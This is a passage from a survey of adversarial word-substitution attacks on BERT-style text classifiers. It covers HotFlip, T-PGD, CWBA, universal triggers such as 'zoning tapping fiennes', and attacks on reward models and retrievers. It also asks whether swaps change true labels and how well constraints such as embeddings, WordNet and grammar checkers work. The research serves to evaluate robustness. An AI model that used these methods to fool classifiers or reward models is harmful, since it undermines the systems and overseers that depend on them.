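3. If the text is new and more similar to the original than any earlier candidate, try it on the victim. Stop if the victim's answer changes, the similarity is above a threshold, and no new word is an antonym of the one it replaced.
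4. Otherwise, compute the gradient on the local model, move the embeddings another small step, and return to step 2.

T-PGD continues from the shifted embeddings even when the text has not changed, so several small steps can add up before any token switches. More than one token can also switch at once. HotFlip, by contrast, must choose a real token at every step.

The loss also includes a term for how well the head can reconstruct the original text. Removing this term raised the success rate against BERT on SST-2 from 97% to 100%, but lowered the similarity score from 0.92 to 0.79 and led to more grammatical errors.

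To test how much the gradient helps, Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with random noise of the same average size and spread. The success rate against BERT on SST-2 dropped from 97% to 47.48%. Using the gradient's direction therefore roughly doubled the success rate that random noise and the head's choice of words achieved without it.

Small steps do not always help. Wallace and colleagues tried projected gradient descent in their attack and found that the HotFlip estimate converged faster.

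### Using the gradient only to rank words

An attacker can use the gradient to choose which words to change and take the replacements from a separate source, such as a thesaurus. Yoo and Qi's A2T (2021) works this way. According to *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), A2T ranks words by gradient and takes replacements from counter-fitted word embeddings, which are word embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart.

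Attacks usually rank words by the length of the loss gradient with respect to each word's embedding. A long gradient means that some small change to the embedding would change the loss sharply. One backward pass scores every word. A common black-box alternative deletes each word in turn and reruns the victim classifier, which takes 39 forward passes for an average AG News item.

The ranking reduces the computation the search needs, but the attack still changes one word at a time, so it doesn't solve the problem of choosing swaps in combination. A large gradient also doesn't mean that any synonym lies in a useful direction, so the top-ranked word can have no replacement that affects the victim classifier.

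Tuck and Verma use the same kind of ranking to detect attacks. Their program hides the 20 highest-ranked words one at a time and measures how far each change moves the model's internal representation of the text. A small neural network then uses the pattern of these shifts to decide whether someone has altered the text. They also tried ranking words by attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens. In all 12 of their tests on word-level attacks, detection was more accurate with gradient ranking than with attention rollout, a standard attention method. In the test with the RoBERTa model on AG News, accuracy was 88.7% with gradient ranking, 79.6% with attention rollout and 77.5% with random selection.

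### Word pieces that imitate typing errors

HotFlip can't edit single characters in a text for BERT, because BERT takes pieces of words as input and so has no gradient for characters. In *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) use an attack called CWBA to show that swapping one piece for another can have the same result as editing a character.

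CWBA first ranks the words by gradient length. It then splits each of the top words into at least three pieces, even if the tokenizer would normally keep the word whole, and replaces only the middle pieces. The forced split matters because a misspelled word usually breaks into more pieces than a correct one. For example, *Boston* is one token, but *bosfon* becomes *bo*, *sf* and *on*.

The attack chooses the new pieces with the Gumbel-softmax and the margin loss, as GBDA does. It also applies the margin loss to the most likely piece at each position, which narrows the gap between the mixture and the final text. Two penalties keep the misspelling close to the original. The first compares vectors that an image-recognition network produces from images of the pieces, so replacing *o* with *0* adds only a small penalty. The second discourages changes in length. In one published example, edits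 including *economy* → *econ0my* changed BERT's prediction from Business to Science/Technology.

On AG News, CWBA lowered BERT's accuracy to 3.2% with an average of 17.3 character edits per text. Liu and colleagues measured 3.5% accuracy and 76.3 edits for GBDA, which replaces tokens without regard to spelling. Removing CWBA's two penalties raised its average to 37.8 edits and lowered accuracy to 2.4%. Choosing the words at random instead of by gradient left accuracy at 54.2%.

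Re-tokenisation is a bigger problem for this attack than for GBDA, because it starts from splits that the tokenizer would not make. About 31% of the words were split differently when the text was re-tokenised. Most of the texts still fooled the victim classifier, but these mismatches accounted for 35% of the failures.

### One sequence for many texts

The methods described so far search for new swaps for each text. Wallace and colleagues instead searched for a universal trigger, a short sequence of tokens that changes the victim model's prediction when added to any text in a dataset. An attacker can find the trigger in advance and use it later without access to the victim model.

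The search begins by placing a placeholder trigger, such as "the the the", in front of a batch of texts. It computes the gradient at each trigger position, averages it over the batch, and uses the average in the HotFlip estimate. The loss is for the wrong label the attacker wants, so the search shortlists the tokens with the lowest estimated loss. A beam search then works through the positions from left to right and scores each candidate by its actual loss on the batch. The process repeats with new batches until the trigger stops improving. The search swaps only tokens in the trigger and leaves the original texts intact.

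Wallace and colleagues first tested the method on SST-2. They excluded words that express sentiment, because the search could otherwise return something like "amazing" for negative reviews. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" reduced one classifier's accuracy on positive sentences from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger reduced it to 46% and a ten-word trigger to 13%.

On SNLI, the search averaged the gradients of two models and excluded a third. Adding *nobody* to the front of the hypothesis still reduced the third model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.88% to 0.50%. But *nobody* can negate the hypothesis, so some of the answers counted as errors may be correct for the changed text. The nonsense trigger for film reviews doesn't raise this doubt, although any reader would notice the added words.

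### Gradient and black-box search compared

Comparisons of gradient and black-box attacks often report the number of queries to the victim model. For BERT on AG News, Liu and colleagues list 5.8 queries for GBDA, 6.1 for CWBA and 213 for BERT-Attack. The first two figures can't include the optimisation, because Guo and colleagues ran GBDA for 100 rounds with ten mixtures in each, or 1,000 evaluations in all, each with a backward pass. They report that GBDA takes about 20 seconds per text, roughly as long as BERT-Attack.

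Results also vary between studies. In the black-box test by Guo and colleagues, GBDA changed 90.7% of BERT's correct answers on AG News, compared with 88.9% for BERT-Attack. Yuan and colleagues found the reverse order on AG News, with 77.66% for GBDA and 81.25% for BERT-Attack. On SST-2 their gap was much wider, with 57.19% for GBDA and 90.36% for BERT-Attack. The two studies used different trained models and settings, so neither ranking is safe to generalise.

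In 2026, Singh and colleagues compared A2T with two black-box attacks, BAE and their own GAversary. BAE uses a masked language model to suggest replacements. GAversary uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of edited texts, combines the edits of the more successful ones and adds random changes. This lets it find swaps that work together without using gradients, though it requires the victim model's scores. The table gives the results for BERT on MR, where clean accuracy was 84.24%. The success rates are calculated from the reported accuracies.

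| Attack | Raw success rate | Words changed | Queries per text | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 29.1% | 12.0% | 18 | 400 s |
| BAE | 56.7% | 13.7% | 63 | 1,484 s |
| GAversary | 76.8% | 20.7% | 133 | 1,547 s |

A2T is the fastest attack and the least successful. This is weak evidence about the value of gradients, because the attacks also follow different rules. A2T can use only close synonyms, while GAversary has no constraint on parts of speech or overall similarity and changes far more words.

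Other recent work avoids gradients even where the attacker has them. *SEP-Attack* optimises texts on a group of local models and then tries them on an unseen victim model. It argues that the gradient methods used on images suit text poorly because text is discrete and models split it into tokens differently, so it uses the local models' scores instead. The attack first swaps more words than its limit allows, then restores the original words that weaken it least. This makes it less dependent on the initial word ranking.

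HotFlip is still in use in 2026. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* applies it to models that score text instead of labeling it, including retrievers, rerankers (which put search results in order), and reward models (which rate a language model's answers during training). The attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or a rejected answer until it outscores the preferred one.

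This study is a fairer test of the gradient because it ran every method of proposing edits inside the same beam search, with 256 candidates per step and at most 512 steps. The alternatives to the gradient were swaps suggested by a masked language model and simple edits such as deleting a character or repeating a word. The table shows the average number of steps, counting failures as 512, and the success rate in brackets.

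| Model under attack | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Simple edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 16.2 (100%) | 33.9 (100%) | 62.7 (99.7%) |
| Reranker | 61.8 (97.9%) | 87.6 (93.8%) | 122 (94.2%) |
| Reward model | 93.8 (95.3%) | 48.6 (99.3%) | 97.9 (93.3%) |

Using gradients halved the number of steps against the retriever and helped less against the reranker. Against the reward model, masked-model swaps, which don't need access to the victim's parameters, took about half as many steps as HotFlip and succeeded more often. The reward model was the largest of the three, with about 3 billion parameters compared with 0.6 billion for the reranker, so it is unclear from this test whether its size or its task made the gradient less useful.

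## When does a swap change the true label?

HotFlip looks for the swap with the highest estimated rise in loss. In a film review whose true label is positive, the estimate is high if the old word counts towards "positive", the new word counts towards "negative", or both. Replacing *good* with *bad* meets both conditions, so *bad* had the highest estimate in the worked example. A search without constraints therefore tends to remove the evidence for the true label, and readers often rely on the same evidence.

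If a classifier makes no mistakes, its answer changes only when the true label changes, so an attack can succeed only by changing the label. With no constraints on the swaps, the raw success rate could approach 100% while the valid success rate stayed at zero. Real classifiers make mistakes that an attacker can look for. A better classifier makes fewer of them, so other things being equal, a larger share of the raw successes against it will be label changes.

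The search uses the original text's true label to compute the loss, but it doesn't check whether a swap has changed that label. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) points out that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations come from the same optimisation problem, which is to find the input closest to the original that gets a different answer. A counterfactual explanation can reasonably tell a user that the answer would have been negative if *good* had been *bad*, but the same swap fails as an attack because it also changes the true label. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two concepts differ formally in how the changed input relates to the true label and in how much distance from the original is tolerable.

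Human judgements partly support the argument. In *Elephant in the Room* (2020), every attack tested, including HotFlip, traded some human agreement with the original sentiment for attack strength. However, agreement was higher at the strongest setting than at the weakest for HotFlip and for TextFooler, a black-box attack that swaps synonyms.

### When the classifier relies on something else

The argument assumes that the classifier relies on the same words that readers do. Classifiers also learn to rely on words that happen to occur with a label in the training data but aren't evidence for it. Swapping such a word in or out can change the prediction without changing the true label.

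*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a BERT classifier trained on film reviews. The classifier correctly labels "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. Changing *film* to *films* flips the prediction to positive, although the review is still negative.

Wallace and colleagues traced their SNLI triggers to accidental cues in the dataset. They ranked the words in the hypotheses by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than chance would predict. The trigger *nobody* ranked first. They then put high-ranking words, chosen without a gradient search, in front of hypotheses that the premise entails. One model's accuracy on these pairs fell from about 89% to 2.26% with *no*, 1.45% with *tv* and 3.77% with *naked*. Adding *no* might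 change how the two sentences relate, but adding *tv* gives a reader no reason to see a contradiction.

Their gradient search for a trigger that would make negative film reviews look positive excluded sentiment words. It returned "comedy comedy blutarsky", which contains no word of praise for the film but lowered accuracy on those reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

A classifier can also rely on the right words but misinterpret them. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a review that calls *Enigma* a good name for a film so obtuse. Replacing *good* with *terrific* made the classifier label the review positive. The swap introduced a word of strong praise, as expected from the argument, but the true label stayed negative because the praise is sarcastic and refers to the title.

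Input reduction, one of the tools for explaining predictions in *AllenNLP Interpret* (2019), also suggests that models and readers use different evidence. The method repeatedly deletes the word with the smallest gradient, as long as the model's answer stays the same. The remaining words are usually nonsense to a reader, yet the model's confidence in its answer remains high.

Misleading gradients also weaken the argument. One of the altered classifiers in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* has its largest gradients on stop words (common words such as *the* and *of*). HotFlip's swaps against this classifier were nonsensical. Such swaps damage the grammar but may leave the sentiment intact.

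The search takes whichever swap has the highest estimate, whether it removes real evidence or exploits an accidental cue. The share of swaps that change the true label therefore depends on the classifier as well as the attack.

### How much of the text carries the label

The task also matters, because the label of a short film review can rest on one adjective. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler, which is supposed to use only synonyms, changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction went from positive to negative, and many readers would agree with the new label.

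The topic of a news story depends on names, places and vocabulary throughout the text. A baseball report that loses the word *baseball* still has its teams, innings and score, so one swap seldom turns it into a business story, even when the attack uses the gradient to find the strongest topic word. An attack that allows enough swaps can still remove the topic words one by one.

In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) give a rough indication of how much text has to change. They asked language models to edit texts until a BERT classifier changed its answer, with feedback after each failed attempt. They then measured the similarity between the old and new texts by comparing their embeddings, with 1 as the maximum. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B with written feedback.

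| Edited text | BERT's answer changed | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB review | 99.6% | 0.90 |
| AG News item | 90.0% | 0.53 |
| SNLI hypothesis | 68.0% | 0.86 |
| SNLI premise | 56.6% | 0.82 |

The news items had much lower embedding similarity to their originals than the reviews did. But these results are based on BERT's answer and don't directly measure the true label. Embeddings also tend to reflect topic, so turning a sports story into a business story will lower the similarity even if the edit is small.

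In natural language inference, the label can depend on a single small word. The premise "Three women are doing yoga in a park" entails "Some women are outdoors", but replacing *some* with *no* produces a contradiction. The premise also entails "Three women are outdoors", and replacing *three* with *four* makes that hypothesis unsupported or false. The effect of replacing *three* with *two* is less clear, because if three women are outdoors then two are, but many readers take "two women" to mean exactly two.

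The original label also affects how easily a swap can change it. Chen and colleagues replaced one word with its antonym in pairs from MNLI and QQP. They left out neutral MNLI pairs because an antonym may well leave them neutral. They also left out QQP pairs whose questions already differed in meaning, because an antonym is unlikely to make them match. In a matching pair about analog and digital systems, changing "difference" to "sameness" in one question is enough to make the two differ in meaning.

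Replacing a word with its antonym can leave the true label of an entailment pair unchanged. Chen and colleagues give a premise that says the weather is great and "we should go out and have fun", with the hypothesis that we should have some outdoor activities. If *great* becomes *bad*, the premise is odd but still entails the hypothesis, which depends only on the second half of the premise. If the task were to classify the premise's sentiment, the same swap could change the true label.

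### Misspelled words and replaced words

Character edits make it easier to remove evidence from the classifier without removing it for readers. Ebrahimi and colleagues changed *opposition* to *oBposition* in a story about the British politician Gordon Brown, and the classifier's answer changed from World to Business. *Opposition* is evidence that the story is about politics, so the gradient led to a word that supports the true label. Readers still have that evidence because they can recognize the misspelled word.

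A word-level attack would replace *opposition* with another dictionary word, which would remove the evidence for readers as well as the classifier. So even if a gradient search targets the most important words in both character-level and word-level attacks, it can change far more true labels when it swaps whole words.

Morris and colleagues note that misspellings preserve meaning only as long as readers can correct them, which becomes harder as errors accumulate. A misspelling can also form another word. Ebrahimi and colleagues list *ships* → *hips* among their character edits, despite HotFlip's vocabulary constraint. Context would usually reveal the error in a story about a navy, though perhaps not in a very short text.

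### Meaning, label and natural wording

Attack papers often conflate three properties of a swap: whether it preserves the text's meaning, whether it preserves the correct label, and whether the result reads naturally. A swap that preserves the meaning usually preserves the label too. Morris and colleagues give an exception, the task of classifying passages as Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing *why* with *wherefore* keeps the meaning but makes the passage more like Early Modern English, so the correct label can change.

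More often, a swap changes a text's meaning without changing its true label. If a swap changes a pitcher's strikeouts from 14 to 12 in a news report, the report becomes inaccurate but still belongs under Sports. In natural language inference, the same swap could change the true label.

| Swap | Task | Same meaning? | Same label? | Natural wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *why* → *wherefore* | Dating English | Yes | It can change | Not in a modern text |
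| *14* → *12* strikeouts | News topic | No | Yes | Yes |
| *mood* → *mooP* | News topic | Yes, once corrected | Yes | No |
| *good* → *bad* in "a good movie" | Sentiment | No | No | Yes |

A synonym from a thesaurus can pass a grammar check and still have the wrong meaning, because the lookup ignores the word's context. Chen and colleagues cite "the whole race of human kind", where *competition* is a synonym of *race* in the wrong sense.

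Natural wording requires more than correct grammar. Morris and colleagues separate grammaticality from "non-suspicion", which means that readers don't suspect anyone has altered the text. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" is grammatical and means much the same as Shakespeare's line, but mixing *gonna* with *thee* reveals the edit. Suspicion also depends on the setting, since a sentence that would seem normal in a young child's homework might look odd in an academic paper.

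Some attackers don't need natural wording. Morris and colleagues mention people who share illegal PDFs. Their readers know the document is altered and don't mind as long as they can understand it. Natural wording is neither necessary nor sufficient for an adversarial example to be valid.

### Texts without an agreed label

Competent readers sometimes disagree about the correct label for a changed text. Such texts are better placed in a third category, because counting them as label-preserving overstates the attack's success and counting them as label changes treats a disputed judgement as settled.

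Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, studied how reliably people and models can tell that an edit has changed the true label. They had five language models rewrite texts from AG News, SST-2 and SNLI to try to change the label. Ninety native English speakers then labeled samples of the rewritten texts, with at least two people labeling each one. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.55, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

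In one case, Llama 3 rewrote a Reuters report about the baseball pitcher Randy Johnson, who struck out 14 batters to help the Arizona Diamondbacks beat the New York Mets. It changed *batters* to *deals*, *innings* to *quarters* and *National League* to *National Exchange*, and added that the team's losing streak was "in the stock market". A second language model, asked to choose a category, started with sports in its written reasoning because of Johnson, then considered the stock-market terms and ended with business.

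The text still describes one team beating another 2–0, so Sports remains a reasonable label. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that readers who recognise Johnson may ignore the business terms, while readers who don't may rely on them. Both reactions are plausible, and neither makes the text clearly a business story. The case shows that a news item can change a lot without clearly leaving its category.

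Across the ten combinations of rewriting model and method, the readers' labels differed from the original labels for 62% to 87% of the AG News texts and 42% to 73% of the SST-2 texts. The models could edit as many words as they chose, so these results don't show that a single swap changes a topic more easily than a sentiment.

For SNLI, the figure was 100% in all ten combinations. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to annotators following inserted keywords. The instructions may also have contributed, since they presented the texts as "explanations" and described the study as a test of how participants simulate a model's behaviour. Agreement between annotators was moderate, so the 100% is weak evidence that every SNLI label really changed.

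Replacing readers with a classifier doesn't solve the problem. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote one set of 45 texts per dataset, and the table shows the share of each set judged to have a new label. The BERT judges were trained on the same dataset they judged.

| Dataset | Readers | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80% | 31% |
| SST-2 | 62% | 87% |
| SNLI | 100% | 60% |

BERT found far fewer label changes than the readers did in news, but more in film reviews. It was an unreliable judge of edited texts, although its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 95% on ordinary AG News items. Even the best judge models differed from the readers by an average of 22.78 percentage points.

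When the annotators produced no majority, the researchers chose a label themselves, so the final rates don't show which cases were disputed. Reporting those cases separately gives a range. Suppose an attack changes a classifier's answer on all 100 texts that it initially got right, and readers agree that 60 kept their label and 25 changed it, but disagree about 15. The valid success rate is 60% if the disputed texts are counted as changed and 75% if they are counted as keeping their label. *Adversarial GLUE* was stricter and discarded disputed texts.

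### When the label changes and the answer does not

A classifier makes the opposite mistake when it keeps its answer after a swap has changed the true label. Chen and colleagues call this obstinacy. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) cites an argument that such cases are worth studying because small edits that change the label show where the correct boundary between two labels lies.

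*Gradient-Based Word Substitution for Obstinate Adversarial Examples Generation in Language Models* (2023) introduces GradObstinate, which uses gradients to search for such cases. It works as follows:

1. Find the word that contributes most to the model's answer, using Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.
2. Add random noise to that word's one-hot vector, with every entry of the noise between −1 and 1.
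3. Adjust the noise by gradient descent to bring the model's output close to its output for the original text. Stop when the answers match or after 1,000 steps.
4. Replace the word with the token that has the largest entry in the resulting vector.
5. Reject the new text if it uses a synonym listed in the dictionary database WordNet, or if GPT-2 judges the two texts similar in meaning.

HotFlip uses the gradient to raise the loss, while GradObstinate uses it to keep the output unchanged. GradObstinate runs from ten random starting points for each text, and the text counts as a success if at least one works. The comparison method replaces the same kind of important word with an antonym. The table gives results on test or validation data.

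| Task | Model | GradObstinate | Antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | Electra | 97.53% | 50.08% |
| Whether two news sentences match in meaning (MRPC) | ALBERT | 95.77% | 0.58% |
| Inference (SNLI) | DistilBERT | 95.08% | 24.13% |
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) | RoBERTa | 89.32% | 5.22% |
| Finding the image for a caption (MSCOCO) | CLIP | 100% | 3.60% |

The gap is partly due to the choice of words, since many nouns and all names lack antonyms. Chen and colleagues' antonym attack, which could try other words in the pair, reached 57% against an ordinarily trained BERT on MNLI.

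The larger doubt is whether the true labels changed. The paper uses WordNet and GPT-2 to check for a change in meaning, but concedes that such a change may leave the label the same, as it does in some of its published examples. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a man aiming a gun and the hypothesis is "An Asian man is surfing". Replacing *Asian* with *pi* leaves the contradiction in place, so the model is right to keep its answer. In an MRPC pair already labeled as different in meaning, the attack changed *pass* to *afghanistan*, which is very unlikely to make the sentences match. A better example of a label change is a film review in which *remarkable* became *improper* and the model still answered "positive".

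Many other replacements leave no clear label. The paper's main illustration changes "The women are doing yoga" to "The women are doing burg", and a reader can't say whether a premise entails the new sentence. The model's confident answer is still a fault, but a different one from keeping the same prediction when a swap clearly reverses the true label.

These replacements often preserved the model's prediction in other sentences too. DistilBERT's prediction stayed the same on 162 of 231 SNLI texts when *burg* replaced *yoga*, and on 29,782 of 32,066 when *unsett* replaced *boy*. The models may treat the new tokens as equivalent to the old words, as the paper suggests, or they may ignore the damaged word and rely on the rest of the sentence. Trying random tokens in the same places would help distinguish these explanations. In a small test from 2023, GPT-3 answered several questions containing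 such tokens as if nothing had changed, while ChatGPT sometimes replied that it couldn't understand the question.

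## Which constraints keep the label, and what do they cost the attack?

Adding a constraint to HotFlip is simple because the program already has an estimate for every word in the vocabulary. It removes the words that violate the constraint and picks the remaining word with the highest estimate. In the worked example, removing *bad* would leave *fine* as the best replacement for *good*.

No program can reliably check whether a swap has changed the true label, and a program that could do so would be a better classifier than the one under attack. Attacks therefore use substitute tests, such as whether two words have similar embeddings. These tests accept some swaps that change the label and reject some that preserve it.

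### Word-level HotFlip

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested word swaps on a convolutional network that sorts SST sentences into positive and negative. They allowed a swap only if it met all of these conditions:

- The two words' embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
- The two words were the same part of speech.
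- The old word was not a stop word, because replacing one usually breaks the grammar.
- The two words were not forms of the same lexeme, as *film* and *films* are.

With one or two swaps per sentence, HotFlip produced 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labeled correctly.

Some of the published examples fool the classifier by strengthening praise in a negative review. In the sarcastic remark about *Enigma*, HotFlip changes *good* to *terrific*. In another review, which complains that a film gives its most sympathetic male character "a nice vomit bath at his wedding", it changes *nice* to *wonderful*. The reviews stay negative because the praise was never sincere. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that such examples are not abundant and conclude that they pose less of a threat to word-level models.

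The constraints didn't guarantee good English. In a complaint that an actor "exudes none of the charm", HotFlip replaced *exudes* with *infuses*. Both are verbs with similar embeddings, but "infuses none of the charm" misuses the verb. The sentence is still a complaint, so it keeps its label. The paper reports no reader test for the 41 examples, so its 2% is a raw success rate.

### Word vectors and dictionaries

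Requiring the same part of speech doesn't stop *bad* from replacing *good*, since both are adjectives. Ordinary word embeddings don't reliably stop it either, because they are learned from the contexts in which words appear, and antonyms share many contexts, as in "the food was good" and "the food was bad". Counter-fitted embeddings, which A2T and TextFooler use, are meant to fix this by moving known antonyms apart.

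Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how well the correction works. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in AG News items, they used WordNet to list synonyms that match the word's sense in the sentence. They then tested how well cosine similarity between counter-fitted embeddings separates these synonyms from other kinds of words, using the area under the precision-recall curve as the score (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

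| Words to separate from right-sense synonyms | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in a different sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

Counter-fitting handles antonyms very well but does little about words used in the wrong sense, because each word has a single embedding for all its senses. The score below 0.5 means other forms of a word tend to be closer to it than its true synonyms. Raising the threshold therefore removes real synonyms and leaves swaps like *vote* → *voted*. HotFlip's lexeme rule blocks these swaps, but it would also block *film* → *films*, the harmless change that fooled BERT in Morris and colleagues' example.

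A dictionary can prevent wrong-sense swaps only if the attack looks up the right sense. In "I highly recommend it", *recommend* means to express a good opinion, and WordNet lists *commend* as a synonym for that sense. For another sense, to push for something, it lists *urge* and *advocate*. PWWS, a black-box attack that takes its replacements from WordNet, uses synonyms from all of a word's senses.

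Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier for AG News. The attacks replaced 26,600 words in total. Only 5,398 of the replacements (about 20%) were synonyms for the original word as it was used in the text. Another 20,055 (about 75%) were synonyms for a different sense of the word, and most of the rest were other forms of it. In one headline, "Wins Grant to Study" became "profits yield to bailiwick".

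These counts depend on software that guesses which sense of a word each sentence uses. They also concern whether a swap preserves meaning, which is a stricter test than whether it preserves the label. In a report about the poisoning of a Ukrainian presidential candidate, PWWS changed *world* to *cosmos* and *blood* to *lineage*, but the item clearly still belongs under World. The raw success rate of 57.25% is therefore doubtful as a measure of synonym attacks, but the share of wrong-sense swaps doesn't show how many true labels changed.

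### Masked language models

A masked language model suggests words that fit the surrounding text, which helps with grammar and avoids some wrong-sense synonyms. In an example from *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), "The restaurant service was poor", a synonym lookup might replace *poor* with *broke*, while a masked language model could suggest *terrible*. But the opposite word often fits the context equally well. Garg and Ramakrishnan note that the model may suggest *bad* as a replacement in "the food was good".

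*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word visible when BERT suggests replacements. If BERT has to fill the gap in "I like the ___", *dog* is as good an answer as *cat*, but if it can see *cat*, its suggestions should be closer in meaning. BERT can still suggest antonyms, so Li and colleagues remove them with a dictionary, but only for sentiment tasks, although an antonym can also change the label of an inference pair.

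For each word that TextFooler had replaced in AG News, Chiang and Lee took 30 candidate substitutes from each of the usual sources and classified them with WordNet. The table shows the average number of each kind.

| Source of the 30 candidates | Right-sense synonyms | Other-sense synonyms | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
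| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Even from the best source, fewer than 1 in 100 candidates are right-sense synonyms. BERT rarely proposes antonyms for these news texts, but it proposes right-sense synonyms only slightly more often. The last column includes unsuitable words, such as *Appliance* and *Chore* for *Team*. It may also include usable replacements that WordNet doesn't list, since Chiang and Lee didn't have readers judge this group.

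The result of using such candidates depends on how they are then filtered. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that used a masked model's suggestions and could also delete words. The attack searched for texts that changed the victim's answer and compared them with the original only at the end, to choose the most similar one. Against a RoBERTa classifier on a fact-checking dataset, its success rate rounded to 100%, and its average automatic similarity score was 0.84.

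Human judges, by contrast, found that 7% of the texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. Almost all the texts they judged came from attacks on that same RoBERTa model. Fazla and colleagues suggest that the masked model caused many of the changes in meaning by producing antonyms and other unsuitable words, and that deletions caused much of the nonsense.

### Sentence encoders

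A sentence encoder turns a whole text into one vector, so an attack can require the vectors of the original and modified texts to have a high cosine similarity. Many attacks use the Universal Sentence Encoder, a general-purpose model that Google released in 2018. In a long text, changing one word has little effect on the similarity score.

A single similarity threshold would be far stricter for short texts than for long ones, regardless of whether the swaps change the label. Li and colleagues' attack changed about nine words in an average IMDB review of 215 words, and the similarity was 0.86. In an average SNLI hypothesis of eight words, it changed about one word, and the similarity was 0.40.

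Some attacks compute encoder similarity only on a window around the swapped word, usually seven words on each side. Chiang and Lee tested this version on AG News by replacing up to ten words per text, using one type of replacement at a time. Antonyms lowered the average similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words left the average at roughly 0.80 or higher, while attacks often set their thresholds around 0.85 or lower. The similarity score mainly reflects how many words the texts share.

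The choice of comparison text also matters. According to Chiang and Lee, BAE compares each new version with the version just before the latest swap. A text can therefore drift far from the original in small steps that each pass the test.

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, tried to test the label more directly. They rejected any text that a natural language inference model gave a probability of 0.2 or more of contradicting the original. They also required an encoder similarity of at least 0.8 and a minimum score for acceptable English. In a small test on financial news, readers judged that 50% of the texts from the most successful token-level attack kept their sentiment label, compared with 59% of those from a paraphrasing model trained to fool the victim classifier.

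During training, the paraphrasing model also learned to soften sentences without contradicting them, for example by adding *nonetheless* at the end. Roth and colleagues had to add a rule against such phrases and another against very short outputs.

### How a good filter can still produce bad examples

A filter's error rate on ordinary swaps can be much lower than its error rate among successful attacks. A swap that changes the true label is much more likely to change the classifier's prediction than a swap that preserves the label, so the few label-changing swaps that pass the filter make up a large share of the successes.

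Suppose an attack considers 1,000 swaps, half of which change the true label. The filter rejects 95% of the swaps that change the true label and 50% of those that don't. The classifier's prediction changes for 80% of the swaps that change the true label and 2% of those that don't.

| | Label changes | Label stays |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate swaps | 500 | 500 |
| Swaps that pass the filter | 25 | 250 |
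| Swaps that also change the victim's answer | 20 | 5 |

Only 9% of the swaps that pass the filter change the true label, but they make up 80% of the successes. A gradient-guided search probably makes this worse, because the swaps it tries first often remove the evidence for the true label.

### Grammar checkers

Grammar checkers don't preserve the label, since "This was a bad movie" is as grammatical as "This was a good movie". They can reject ungrammatical sentences, but they miss many errors. LanguageTool, an open-source checker, uses thousands of hand-written rules and statistics on unusual word sequences.

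Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG News items in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to ungrammatical forms. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per item. An attack that combines a high embedding threshold with this checker will therefore favour wrong forms of words, since the threshold accepts them and the checker often misses them. One such attack changed "turmoil in world oil market" to "turmoil in world oil marketed".

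### Stricter constraints and lower success rates

To measure how much an attack weakens under better constraints, Morris and colleagues changed the constraints of an existing attack and kept its search. They first asked crowd workers whether the swaps made by TextFooler and GeneticAttack, another black-box synonym attack, preserved the meaning of the text. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and collected ten ratings per example, from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree").

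TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, well below the 4 ("Agree") that the researchers considered necessary. Morris and colleagues warn that the question's wording affects ratings, because people asked only whether two texts are "similar" tend to give high ratings to texts that share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

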